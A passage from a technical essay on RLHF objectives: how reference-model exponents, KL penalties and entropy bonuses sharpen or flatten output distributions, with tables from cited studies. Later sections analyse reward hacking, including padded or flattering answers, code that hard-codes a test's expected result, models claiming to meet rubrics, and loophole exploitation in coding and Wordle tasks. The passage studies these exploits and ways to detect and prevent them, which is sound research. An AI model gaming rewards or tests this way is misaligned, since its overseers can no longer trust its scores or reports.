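Training can also widen the gap between equally good answers on its way to the solution. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a model that adjusts one score per outcome by gradient ascent on average reward, with no KL penalty. The odds between outcomes i and j change at the rate:

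d/dt log(π_i/π_j) = π_i · a_i − π_j · a_j

where a_i is the reward of outcome i minus the current average reward. If two outcomes have equal rewards above the average, the more frequent one receives the larger update.

Suppose two correct answers have initial probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, and a single wrong answer has 0.5. Integrating the equation until the wrong answer's probability falls to 1% moves the odds between the correct answers from 1.5:1 to about 4.8:1. Sharpening the initial distribution would take an exponent of about 3.9 to produce the same odds. Anyone who measured only the final odds could easily mistake the effect of training for that of a likelihood term.

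Adding a KL penalty to average-reward training changes the gradient and gives the objective a single best solution, which keeps the reference odds between tied answers. Sinha and colleagues instead present collapse as inevitable for average-reward training, with the KL penalty only opposing it. The two accounts are compatible if the penalty is weak and training stops early. The odds then move quickly away from their reference values while the model is learning to avoid wrong answers, and the penalty has little time to restore them.

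To test the effect, Sinha and colleagues trained a policy on a grid with equally rewarded regions in its corners. With GRPO, the policy put most of its probability on one region, even with an entropy bonus. Dividing each reward by the outcome's frequency restored all four regions of the two-dimensional grid and cut the error in the learned distribution from 0.028 to 0.003. The error fell much less in four dimensions, from 0.00052 to 0.00037. An entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform reference model, and a uniform distribution raised to any power is still uniform, so a reference exponent cannot explain any of this collapse.

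Something similar appears in larger models. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, define a strategy as a group of solutions that training updates strengthen or weaken together. They argue that common reinforcement-learning methods push probability towards a single strategy until accuracy collapses. They observed this collapse on Qwen and Phi models with five training recipes, two of which included a divergence penalty. They also prove, in a simplified model of strategies, that a fixed penalty can't prevent concentration when λ times the gap between the two best strategies' rewards is large enough.

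None of these experiments varied the reference exponent on its own, so they can't show how much collapse a given γ would add. They do show that collapse is weak evidence of an exponent above 1. In the Tulu 3 comparison, typicality bias could explain at most the 10-point drop during DPO, and reward strength and training dynamics may account for part of that drop.

A likelihood constraint would still sharpen the distribution that earlier training stages produced. Developers often use the model from one stage as the reference model for the next. If the first stage has moved the odds between two equally good answers from 1.5:1 to 4.8:1, a constraint with τ = 2 in the next stage moves them to 23:1.

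## The case for choosing the exponent deliberately

The problems with sharpening mostly arise when the exponent is above 1 and the request has many good answers, so they don't make 1 the right value. An exponent of 1 is a by-product of the KL penalty, which gives likelihood and entropy the same weight. A developer can set the two weights separately, and on this third view the exponent should depend on the task.

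Suppose each question has four possible answers, and a model gives them with probabilities 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. The most likely answer is correct on half of the questions, and one of the other three is correct on the rest. The table shows how often the model finds the correct answer when it draws from p^τ.

| Reference exponent, τ | Correct in one attempt | Correct at least once in ten attempts |
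|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27% | 95% |
| 1 | 30% | 94% |
| 2 | 36% | 89% |
| 4 | 45% | 71% |

With one attempt, sharpening helps because the model's most likely answer is correct more often than any other. With ten attempts, the model solves nearly all the questions where its most likely answer is correct, whatever the exponent. The result then depends on the other questions, where the chance of a correct answer per attempt falls from 20% at τ = 1 to 5% at τ = 4.

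Tomihari and Sato prove a covariance rule that determines when a higher exponent helps on a single attempt. At a fixed λ, raising the exponent improves the average output exactly when better outputs tend to be more likely. Whether this holds varies by task, and the rule doesn't cover the variety of outputs or the best of several.

### Separate weights for entropy and likelihood

A floor on entropy, unlike one on likelihood, lowers the exponent. If the entropy floor has multiplier η, the solution is:

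π(y) = p(y)^(1/(1+η)) · exp(λr(y)/(1+η)) / C

Soft Preference Learning, the method of Slocum and colleagues, gives entropy and likelihood their own weights. It maximises:

E_π[r(y)] + α · H(π) − β · H(π, p)

H(π, p) is the cross-entropy of π against p. The reference exponent is β/α and the reward strength is 1/α. Slocum and colleagues recommend an α somewhat larger than β, which flattens the distribution.

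The motivation is that people disagree. Suppose 80% of raters prefer answer A to answer B. Reward models usually set the probability of preferring one output to another to σ(difference in reward), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), so an 80% preference corresponds to a reward difference of log 4. If A and B are equally likely under p, the trained model's odds of giving A rather than B are 4^λ to 1. At λ = 10, a typical strength, the odds are about a million to one, so the model gives A 99.9999% of the time. With α = 1, the odds are 4 to 1, which matches the raters' preferences.

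The reference exponent has no effect in this example, because A and B are equally likely under p. The whole correction comes from reducing λ from 10 to 1, and an ordinary KL penalty with a coefficient of 1 would do the same. The exponent matters when the reference model gives A and B different probabilities. If B were nine times as likely as A, an ordinary penalty at λ = 1 would give A only 31% of the time, whereas Soft Preference Learning with α = 1 and β = 0.1 would give A 76% of the time. A low exponent lets a developer weaken the reward without letting the reference probabilities dominate the result.

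Training doesn't require a separate reward model. Solving the formula for the reward gives:

r(y) = α · log π(y) − β · log p(y) + α · log C

The constant cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two outputs for the same prompt. Substituting the difference into σ gives a loss for each comparison in which people preferred y₊ to y₋:

−log σ(α · log(π(y₊)/π(y₋)) − β · log(p(y₊)/p(y₋)))

With α = β this is the DPO loss, so the method adds one number to a standard training procedure.

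### Quality and diversity in chat

Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on human comparisons of chatbot replies, at whole-output temperatures (α/β) from 1 to 11. They paired each of three quality measures with each of three diversity measures, using 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. In all nine pairings, Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off than DPO with a raised token temperature. In six of them, it also beat DPO combined with methods that discard unlikely tokens.

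One of the three quality measures was average surprisal under the reference model, so a third of the comparisons measure typicality rather than quality. The other two were a second reward model, trained on the same dataset, and a benchmark of mostly technical requests with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

The clearest advantage was readability. When the DPO model wrote two-sentence doctor stories at a token temperature of 1.4, some broke down into non-words. Soft Preference Learning at α/β = 2 produced varied stories with far fewer such errors.

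Quality still fell when α was large. Slocum and colleagues suggest that noise in the preference data may be one reason. Raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in the dataset. If much of that disagreement is random error, a model that matches the raters' proportions also reproduces their mistakes. Overweighting the majority would then filter out errors, as a majority vote does.

Flattening can also make some exploits more common, as it did with the garbled exploit in the four-reply example. It moves probability away from the outputs that were most likely after the tilt, and some of it goes to outputs that should stay rare.

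Slocum and colleagues also checked whether the models' confidence in multiple-choice answers matched their accuracy. DPO made the match worse than it was before preference training. Raising α soon made it better than it was before that training, and temperatures slightly above 1 also gave slightly higher accuracy than DPO.

### Many attempts at a maths problem

In another experiment, Slocum and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on a large preference dataset. They gave it up to 128 attempts at each problem from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, and MATH, a set of competition maths problems. A problem counted as solved if any attempt was correct, which amounts to best-of-N with a perfect checker. They classed a GSM8K problem as hard if another Mistral model needed more than 64 attempts to solve it.

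The table gives the percentage of problems solved within 128 attempts. It includes results for Soft Preference Learning (SPL) at α/β = 1.1 (τ = 0.91) and α/β = 1.2 (τ = 0.83).

| Problems | DPO | DPO, token temperature 1.1 | SPL, τ = 0.91 | SPL, τ = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, hard | 48.8 | 54.1 | 58.3 | 43.1 |
| GSM8K, medium | 85.3 | 80.2 | 81.1 | 74.4 |
| GSM8K, easy | 98.8 | 98.5 | 98.4 | 98.2 |
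| MATH, hard | 28.0 | 30.6 | 29.2 | 31.9 |
| MATH, medium | 69.1 | 62.7 | 62.0 | 67.0 |
| MATH, easy | 92.8 | 94.5 | 92.6 | 86.1 |

On hard GSM8K problems, mild flattening beat standard DPO by about 10 percentage points and DPO with a raised token temperature by about 4. Standard DPO was best on medium problems and on nearly all the easy ones. With one attempt per problem, standard DPO solved 34.2% of the easy GSM8K problems and the mildly flattened model solved 24.3%.

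The four-answer example shows this pattern. If one attempt succeeds with probability c, at least one of N succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − c)^N. At N = 128, an easy problem can still be solved after c falls substantially, while a hard problem's chance of being solved rises almost in proportion to c. Flattening also wastes fewer attempts on repeats. Among 128 solutions from the DPO model, 30% to 40% repeated earlier ones, and Soft Preference Learning produced 17% more distinct solutions on GSM8K and 10% more on MATH.

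The gain depends on the exponent, the problem set and the sampling method. Lowering the exponent from 0.91 to 0.83 turned a 10-point lead on hard GSM8K problems into a 6-point deficit, but the lower exponent did better on hard MATH problems. When Slocum and colleagues repeated the test with min-p sampling, which drops tokens much less likely than the top one, DPO did best on the hard GSM8K problems and Soft Preference Learning did best on the hard MATH problems.

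These tests also don't isolate the reference exponent. Raising α from 0.10 to 0.11 lowers both τ, from 1 to 0.91, and the reward strength, from 10 to 9.1. A control would need a reward strength of 9.1 and an exponent of 1, which is ordinary DPO with a coefficient of 0.11. Without that control, the improvement could come from the weaker reward, the lower exponent or both.

### Flattening a coding agent

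*Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to models that fix software bugs. Its method, EntroPO, trains an agent that reads a bug report, searches the code, runs commands and edits files over up to 200 steps. The objective has a KL coefficient of 0.1 and an extra entropy bonus of 0.01, which give a reference exponent of 0.1/0.11, or 0.91, and a reward strength of 9.1. These are the same values as in the milder setting in the maths tests.

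For two successful attempts with equal reward, EntroPO raises their odds under the reference model to the power 0.91. That reduces odds of 10 to 1 only to about 8 to 1. But a long sequence of actions can have a surprisal of hundreds of nats. If two sequences differ by 50 nats, the same exponent multiplies the odds of the rarer one relative to the other by about 94.

Training began with supervised fine-tuning on successful examples of tool use. The preference stage then favored attempts that passed automated tests over attempts that failed. Yu and colleagues built one version with DPO and another with KTO, a related method that uses a good or bad label for each attempt instead of comparing pairs. The table shows the percentage of issues the KTO version resolved on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bug reports.

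| Model | After supervised fine-tuning | EntroPO, one attempt | EntroPO, best of 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.4 | 5.2 | 11.5 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 7.0 | 10.1 | 17.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 43.8 | 51.6 | 59.4 |
| GLM-4.5-Air (106B) | 51.5 | 53.5 | 58.7 |

The gains in the table reflect preference training, the entropy bonus and, in the last column, a procedure for choosing among attempts. To measure the bonus's effect, Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-Coder-30B with the same preference methods but no entropy bonus. EntroPO did better with one attempt, and its lead grew as the number of attempts rose to 16. Raising the token temperature of the model trained without the bonus didn't close the gap, and temperatures above 0.9 made results worse.

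The lead on single attempts is surprising because flattening lowered single-attempt accuracy in the maths tests. More variety can't easily explain this lead, so the bonus may also have helped training. As in the maths tests, the bonus changed both the exponent and the reward strength.

Variety did increase. Yu and colleagues ran the 4-billion-parameter model ten times on each problem and compared its internal representations at the end of each run, using a similarity score where 1 means identical direction. Average similarity was 0.913 with ordinary DPO and 0.864 with EntroPO. For KTO, it fell from 0.905 to 0.872.

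The selection procedure also matters, because a user receives only one of the 16 attempts. It discards attempts that are unfinished, break existing tests or are rated almost certainly wrong by a trained verifier. From the rest, it picks the longest attempt on SWE-bench Verified but the shortest on SWE-bench Lite, a related set of 300 problems. On Lite, picking the shortest resolved 49.2% of problems, compared with 47.1% for a random pick, so some of the reported gain comes from a rule fitted to the benchmark.

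### Sharpening without a reward

Karan and Du instead used an exponent above 1. Reinforcement learning on checked answers makes language models much better at reasoning, and several researchers suspect that it mostly sharpens abilities the original model already has. If so, sharpening the original model directly should give a similar improvement. Karan and Du tested this by sampling from p^4 with no training and no external reward.

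The sampler repeatedly rewrites part of a draft and keeps or rejects each change. It works through an answer in blocks of 192 tokens and makes ten rewriting attempts per block. For a typical maths answer, this generates about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

They compared it with ordinary sampling, sampling at a token temperature of 0.25, and GRPO training on maths problems. The tests were MATH500 (competition maths), HumanEval (short programming tasks) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). All values are the percentage of questions answered correctly, with one answer per question.

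| Model and method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Token temperature 0.25 | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling, τ = 4 | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, ordinary sampling | 40.0 | 21.3 | 27.3 |
| Token temperature 0.25 | 47.8 | 58.5 | 29.3 |
| Power sampling, τ = 4 | 50.8 | 73.2 | 36.4 |
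| GRPO | 40.6 | 13.4 | 35.9 |

For Qwen2.5-Math on MATH500, power sampling recovered 87% of the improvement from GRPO. A low token temperature, which needs no extra compute, recovered 67%. Sharpening of some kind accounts for most of the improvement, and sharpening whole outputs, which is compute-intensive, adds a smaller part. The Phi comparison is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning, because GRPO barely improved that model on maths and made it worse at programming.

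The programming result for Phi also depends heavily on the baseline. Tomihari and Sato ran the same sampler on the same model and got 71.2% on HumanEval, close to Karan and Du's 73.2%. But ordinary sampling scored 54.9% in their run, compared with 21.3% in Karan and Du's, so the gain was 16 points instead of 52. Differences in sampling settings or grading may explain the gap. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math, their results were closer to Karan and Du's: 50.8% for ordinary sampling, 68.3% for low token temperature and 71.4% for power sampling.

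Sharpening whole outputs doesn't necessarily shorten them, even though surprisal adds up over tokens. Karan and Du's power samples on MATH500 averaged 679 tokens, compared with 600 for ordinary samples. Tomihari and Sato's measurements suggest that this is because power samples have lower surprisal per token, averaging 0.077 nats compared with 0.316 for ordinary samples. Multiplying by the average lengths gives roughly 52 nats for a power sample and 190 for an ordinary answer, so the power samples were far more likely as whole texts despite being longer.

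Sharpening helps here because correct maths answers tend to be likely under a model that is already good at maths. Tomihari and Sato also tested a network with random weights, where likelihood is not tied to correctness. Power sampling raised its average log-probability per token from −13.4 to −12.4, but accuracy stayed at zero. They then made artificial rewards by mixing log-probability with random numbers. The change in reward from power sampling grew roughly in proportion to the reward's covariance with log-probability, as their theorem predicts.

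Since KL-penalised training on log p has the same solution as power sampling, Tomihari and Sato tried to move the computation from answering to training. In their method, power self-distillation, they drew power samples for 500 training problems and fine-tuned the model on them. With ordinary sampling, the new model scored 64.3% on MATH500, up from 50.8%. At a token temperature of 0.25 it scored 72.2%, about the same as power sampling from the original model. On HumanEval, its score with ordinary sampling rose only from 32.0% to 41.6%, while power sampling scored 53.8%.

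Power sampling seems to reduce variety less than GRPO does. On MATH500, Karan and Du counted a problem as solved if any of k answers was correct. GRPO's advantage levelled off as k grew, while power sampling stayed ahead of GRPO for every k above 1 and solved about as many problems as the original model at large k. p^4 can still be less varied than p, since raising the exponent never increases entropy. The measure doesn't show whether the solutions became more alike, so it wouldn't detect the repetition that matters in jokes or stories.

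Karan and Du found that τ = 4 was best on MATH500, with little change in accuracy for exponents above 2. All these experiments had λ = 0, so they don't show which exponent is best for a model that is also optimised against a learned reward.

### When to sharpen and when to flatten

The two recommendations are compatible when they apply to different uses. A high exponent makes sense when a question has one checkable answer, the model usually assigns that answer high probability, and the user will see only one attempt. If a checker can pick the correct answer out of many attempts, the exponent should be lower, and on the hardest problems it may need to be below 1.

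Flattening is useful for requests with many acceptable answers, such as a story or a joke, even if each user asks only once. A developer who serves the same request to thousands of people draws thousands of samples, and a sharp distribution gives those people the same few jokes. How far the developer can flatten the distribution then depends on how quickly quality falls.

The exponents 4 and 0.91 also apply to different starting models. Karan and Du mostly sharpened models that had not been through preference training. Slocum and colleagues flattened outputs that preference training, with a reward strength of 10, had already concentrated. If one training stage turns p into p^4, an exponent of 0.5 in the next gives p^2, which is still sharper than the original model. An exponent is therefore meaningful only relative to its reference model.

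A model that handles every kind of request may need more than one exponent. Soft Preference Learning and power self-distillation fix the exponent during training, although a developer could train with different weights for different kinds of prompt. Power sampling lets a developer choose a new exponent for each request, but it uses almost nine times the usual number of tokens. Wang and colleagues calibrate τ and λ together on labelled examples instead of choosing them by rule. Those examples must resemble the requests the model will receive.

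## Are exploits unlikely under the reference model?

An exponent above 1 penalises unlikely outputs, so it deters exploits only if they are less likely under the reference model than the good answers they replace. Some clearly are, such as a garbled string or an answer with bizarre formatting, which a reward model may score highly but the reference model would almost never produce. Others are ordinary text, such as a padded answer, a flattering reply, a confident error or plausible code that passes a test without solving the problem.

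*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) mentions repetitive, verbose and stylistically exaggerated outputs as typical results of reward hacking. *OPD Before RL* (2026) gives a fluent example from science tasks graded with rubrics. One model learned to claim that its answers met the rubric instead of supplying the required content. After 600 training steps, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of its responses for such claims. The model's score fell from 0.830 to 0.404 when the grader was told to give no credit for these claims alone. Before this training, the model had imitated answers written to satisfy the rubric, so such claims may already have been likely under its reference model.

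Whether an exploit counts as unlikely also depends on whether the constraint uses total surprisal or surprisal per token. This table illustrates the difference with invented numbers.

| Output | Tokens | Nats per token | Total surprisal | Whole-output constraint | Per-token constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 200 | 0.50 | 100 | Baseline | Baseline |
| Garbled string | 200 | 10 | 2,000 | Penalises it | Penalises it |
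| Padded answer | 400 | 0.40 | 160 | Penalises it | Favours it |
| Flattering answer | 200 | 0.45 | 90 | Favours it | Favours it |
| Code that hard-codes a test's expected result | 20 | 1.50 | 30 | Favours it | Penalises it |

At a fixed λ, raising τ from 1 to 2 multiplies the odds of the flattering answer against the honest one by e^10, or about 22,000. If the developer instead holds the average proxy reward fixed, the exploit loses probability only if it is less likely under the reference model than its reward predicts, as the covariance formula showed.

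### Exploits that the KL penalty already stops

Suppose an exploit has Δs more nats of surprisal under the reference model than a good answer, and Δr more proxy reward. The exploit is more likely than the good answer when Δr is greater than τΔs/λ. Raising the exponent from 1 to τ therefore changes which is more likely only when Δs is between λΔr/τ and λΔr.

At λ = 10, Δr = 1 and τ = 2, that range is 5 to 10 nats, or 0.025 to 0.05 nats per token in a 200-token answer. At either exponent, an exploit is more likely than the good answer if its extra surprisal is below 5 nats, and less likely if it is above 10. Above 10 nats, the constraint still makes the exploit rarer.

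Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, measured the likelihood of one garbled string. They searched for token sequences that a 7-billion-parameter reward model, Starling, would score highly. The best sequence they found had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the chat model Llama 2-chat. That is about 10 nats per token, close to what random tokens would give. Its reward was between 1.9 and 2.6 points above the chat model's average. (The paper's arithmetic is inconsistent about the sign of that average.)

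At λ = 10, this reward advantage adds at most 26 nats, so the plain KL penalty alone makes the string extremely rare. At λ = 1,000, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, it adds at least 1,900 nats, and the string becomes more likely than a typical answer. If a typical answer of the same length has 1 nat of surprisal per token, an exponent of 3 makes the typical answer more likely again. The constraint is therefore most useful against garbled text when the reward is very strong.

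### Likelihood and distance from normal output

The argument for the constraint depends on surprisal being a measure of how far an output is from what the reference model normally writes. In *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024) tested this on ordinary samples. For each of 1,000 instructions, they drew 128 responses from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. They converted each response into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning, reduced the embeddings to 2, 5 or 10 dimensions, and measured each one's distance from the centre of the sample.

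The average correlations between log-probability and distance from the centre were between 0.04 and 0.10, with standard deviations of about 0.2 across instructions. If likely responses were close to the centre, the correlations would be strongly negative. A response's average similarity to the other samples correlated much more strongly with distance, between −0.56 and −0.85, partly because Jinnai and colleagues computed similarity and distance from the same embeddings.

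The weak result for log-probability has two likely causes, length and wording. In an experiment by Ichihara and colleagues with a similar set-up, a response's probability mostly reflected its length, so surprisal per token might correlate better with distance. Jinnai and colleagues point out that a KL calculation treats "Yes I will do it." and "Yes I'll do it." as completely different outputs, although they mean the same thing.

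Garbled exploits could still have very low likelihood despite these correlations. The samples came from nucleus sampling with p = 0.9, which would rarely produce garbled text, and nobody labelled exploits among them. The result is more relevant to fluent exploits. Among a model's ordinary responses, a difference of 5 or 10 nats is very weak evidence about whether the content is unusual, yet a difference of that size can determine which output the constraint favours.

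### When an exploit is as likely as a good answer

*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) starts from the case where two outputs are equally likely under the reference model. Likelihood then gives no help, and the proxy reward alone determines their relative odds, whatever the exponent.

GARDO works with image generators and applies the KL penalty only to the images whose proxy reward is most out of line with two other reward models. For each image, it calculates the share of other images in the batch that the image beats on the proxy, then subtracts the image's average share on the other two models. An image that beats 95% of the batch on the proxy but only 20% and 30% on the other two has a gap of 0.70. A large gap suggests that the proxy overrates the image, so GARDO penalises the images with the largest gaps, about 10% of them.

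GARDO also replaces the reference model with the current model from time to time, and gives extra weight to good images that differ from the rest. He and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on two tasks, drawing legible text and following prompts about the number and position of objects. The table gives each task's proxy score and HPSv3, a human-preference score not used in training.

| Training method | Text task, proxy | Text task, HPSv3 | Object task, proxy | Object task, HPSv3 |
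|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.58 | 9.70 | 0.63 | 9.70 |
| No KL penalty | 0.92 | 8.32 | 0.94 | 6.91 |
| KL penalty on all images | 0.86 | 9.89 | 0.81 | 10.17 |
| GARDO without the diversity weighting | 0.91 | 9.22 | 0.95 | 8.61 |
| Full GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 0.95 | 9.27 |

GARDO kept the high proxy scores seen in training without a penalty and avoided much of the loss in HPSv3. The ordinary penalty gave better HPSv3 scores on both tasks, but lower proxy scores after the same number of steps. The comparison can't isolate the effect of choosing which images to penalise, because GARDO also updated the reference model and used a larger penalty coefficient.

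He and colleagues did not report how likely the suspicious images were under the reference model. Their experiment suggests that disagreement between reward models can identify overrated outputs without using likelihood, though this requires running additional reward models.

Another concern is good outputs that the reference model rarely produces. In a small simulated example, GARDO found a high-reward cluster with a tenth of the other clusters' density under the reference model. At equal rewards, an exponent of 2 on the reference density would raise the odds against such a cluster from 10:1 to 100:1.

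### Unbounded reward errors

Likelihood also fails as a protection if reward errors grow too quickly. Suppose a model outputs one particular exploit y, with surprisal s, with probability ε, and otherwise samples from the reference model. Call the resulting distribution π. Its two costs are:

KL(π‖p) ≤ ε · s

E_p[log p] − E_π[log p] = ε · (s − H(p))

The first line follows from the convexity of KL divergence. When ε is small but still much larger than p(y), Kwa and colleagues give the closer approximation ε · log(ε/p(y)), which equals ε · (s − log(1/ε)). When s is much larger than both log(1/ε) and the reference model's entropy, both costs are close to ε · s.

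Now suppose that as exploits become less likely, their proxy reward grows faster than their surprisal s, for example as s²/100. The table shows how often the model must output a given exploit to raise its average reward by about 10 points, ignoring the reward it loses by producing other outputs less often.

| Surprisal, s | Proxy reward | Required probability, ε | Upper limit on either cost, in nats |
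|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.001 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.1 |

The KL divergence and the drop in average likelihood both shrink towards zero while the gain in reward stays the same. Neither a KL limit nor a likelihood floor below the reference model's average can prevent this. True quality hardly changes, because the model behaves like the reference model almost all the time.

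The constraint does make a difference if the proxy reward grows in proportion to surprisal, as k · s. The penalised objective subtracts 1/λ per nat of KL and γ/λ per nat of lost log-likelihood, for a total of τ/λ. The exploit is worthwhile when k exceeds τ/λ, so the constraint multiplies the threshold by τ. For example, at λ = 10 and k = 0.2, the exploit is worthwhile at τ = 1 but not at τ = 3. If the reward grows more slowly than surprisal, sufficiently unlikely exploits are not worthwhile at any exponent of 1 or more.

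Kwa and colleagues prove a general version for KL. They call a reward heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a score x falls more slowly than any exponential in x. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, some distribution has an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model. They construct it by moving a probability of c/t onto the outputs that score above t. As t grows, the average reward rises by at least about c, and the KL divergence approaches zero.

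This proof works by moving probability to a whole group of outputs, so the constraint may hold in some cases where the KL penalty fails. KL depends on the group's total probability, whereas average log-likelihood depends on the surprisal of each text. Suppose the proxy gives one point per token and the lengths of the reference model's answers are heavy-tailed. Making very long answers more common can add almost no KL. But if each token has h nats of surprisal, raising the average score by c points lowers average log-likelihood by about c · h nats, however long the answers are. A floor on the whole output's log-likelihood could therefore stop this padding, but a per-token floor could not.

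A real reward model accepts only finitely many inputs, so it has a highest possible score, and these limits are idealised. Sriraman and Block also assume bounded rewards. Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in practice. Starling's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, although its scores for random token sequences were harder to classify.

Optimising a proxy reward can fail even when its errors have light tails. Kwa and colleagues prove that if true reward is unbounded, errors are independent of it, and both have light tails, then true reward grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens, but they doubt that real errors are independent. In one counterexample, errors occur only on outputs of middling quality, so selecting for an extremely high proxy score returns mediocre outputs. They suggest that this kind of dependence explains the over-optimisation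 that Gao and colleagues measured.

### Measured likelihoods of reward hacks

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have compared the reference-model probabilities of labelled exploits and honest answers to the same full prompt. The closest measurement comes from *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026), which studies requests with constraints that a program can check. In one case, DeepSeek V4 Pro had to answer a question using exactly five numbers, and replied only "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". This reply satisfied the constraint but scored 2.00 out of 10 for quality. Without the constraint, the model's answer to the same question scored 9.33.

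Training on the program's checks alone raised constraint satisfaction from 27% to 45%, averaged over five model configurations, while quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96. The answers also became less likely under the reference model. Yoon and colleagues found the same combination when they compared three pairs of publicly released OLMo 3 models from before and after reinforcement learning.

This fits the idea that exploits are unlikely, but the measurement left the constraints out of the prompt. Without the constraint in the prompt, a good answer that obeys an odd constraint would also have a low probability. The five-number reply might be fairly likely once the prompt includes the request for five numbers. The likelihood constraint uses the probability given the full prompt, which these results don't include.

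Yoon and colleagues also tried rewarding likelihood directly. The average log-likelihood rose from −1.50 to −0.68 per token, but quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91 as the model exploited the likelihood reward with long, repetitive text. Their remedy gives a bonus for likelihood within a band and no reward at all above it. The failure applies most directly to per-token constraints. A whole-output constraint would penalise the repetitive answers if they were more than 2.2 times as long as the earlier ones, because their total surprisal would then be higher.

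Other studies count how often models exploit a reward, which estimates the total probability of all exploits. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a tool-use benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited the reward in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, a variant trained with reinforcement learning, in 13.9%. Exploits with a total probability of 0.6% have a surprisal of only 5.1 nats as a group, even if each transcript has hundreds. At λ = 10, a plain tilt would make them as common as all other outputs combined if they earned about 0.5 more reward. The group's total doesn't determine the effect of a higher exponent, which also depends on how that probability is divided among individual texts.

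The initial frequency of exploits also doesn't determine what training will do. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, ran reinforcement learning on coding tasks 325 times and recorded how long it took for at least half of a model's attempts to exploit a loophole. Models that exploited it more often at the start sometimes took longer to reach that point. The learning rate, the number of attempts per problem and the order of the problems all affected the timing. Measuring reference likelihood would therefore test the argument about the exact solution, but it wouldn't predict the course of a particular training run.

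### A measurement that would settle the question

Most of the data for a direct test already exist. Deng and colleagues recorded more than 19.3 million attempts, with their rewards and a label for each detected exploit, and plan to release them. Researchers could use the initial model to compute the log-probability of each attempt given its full prompt, then compare the log-probabilities of exploits and honest solutions to the same problem.

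Suppose exploits and honest solutions both earn the full reward and failures earn nothing. By the covariance formula, slightly tightening the likelihood floor at a fixed average reward reduces exploits only if their average log-probability under the reference model is below that of honest solutions. The formula averages over the current model's outputs, so researchers should repeat this comparison at several stages of training. They should also report both total and per-token log-probabilities, because hard-coded answers and padding can reverse the result.

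When the proxy is a learned reward model, researchers could use a stronger gold model to find outputs that the proxy overrates. Because proxy rewards vary continuously, researchers would then check whether those outputs are less likely under the reference model than a straight-line prediction from their proxy rewards.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) gave three models series of ten Wordle games in which they could find the hidden solution. The models often needed several games to discover the exploit, but after using it once they almost always used it again. If a reference model behaves similarly, most of the surprisal comes from the first exploit, and later ones are likely given the transcript so far. Averaging over the whole transcript would hide this, so researchers should score an agent's first exploit separately.

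## Does the likelihood term raise true quality in tests?

Researchers can test the constraint without knowing how likely exploits are, by adding a likelihood term to an optimisation procedure and measuring whether true quality rises. Best-of-N takes the least compute to test because it needs no training.

Jinnai and colleagues tried a rule called KL-regularised best-of-N. It draws N candidates from the reference model and picks the one that maximises:

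r(y) − β · KL(π_y‖p)

Here π_y is the distribution that always outputs y, so its divergence from p has a single term, log(1/p(y)), the surprisal of y. The rule therefore picks the candidate with the highest r(y) + β · log p(y).

Despite its name, this rule adds the likelihood constraint rather than the usual KL penalty, because a single chosen output has no entropy and only the likelihood part of the penalty remains. In soft best-of-N, a candidate's weight under the constraint is exp(λr + γ log p). As λ and γ grow with γ/λ fixed at β, soft best-of-N converges to choosing the candidate with the highest r + β · log p. The constraint therefore deducts β units of proxy reward for each nat of surprisal.

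### Results with five reward models

Ichihara and colleagues tested this rule on the three kinds of prompt from their length measurements: general instructions (from the AlpacaFarm dataset), harmlessness and helpfulness. For each prompt, they chose among the 128 Mistral responses using one of five proxy reward models. They tuned β on 1,000 separate prompts per dataset, trying values from 0.0001 to 20. A stronger reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, provided the gold reward.

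They also tested two penalties, one that favours responses similar in meaning to the other candidates and one that penalises short responses. The table gives each rule's percentage win rate against plain best-of-128, counting ties as half a win. The random draw ignores the proxy reward.

| Prompts | Rule | OASST | SHP-Large | SHP-XL | PairRM | RM-Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm | Random draw | 20.5 | 30.3 | 29.4 | 27.1 | 3.0 |
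| AlpacaFarm | Likelihood | 47.7 | 26.4 | 26.2 | 50.0 | 48.6 |
| AlpacaFarm | Similarity | 50.6 | 50.2 | 49.0 | 50.7 | 49.9 |
| AlpacaFarm | Length | 52.0 | 50.3 | 50.2 | 50.1 | 50.8 |
| Harmlessness | Random draw | 26.7 | 52.7 | 46.3 | 28.0 | 7.1 |
| Harmlessness | Likelihood | 48.2 | 46.9 | 40.4 | 50.0 | 47.4 |
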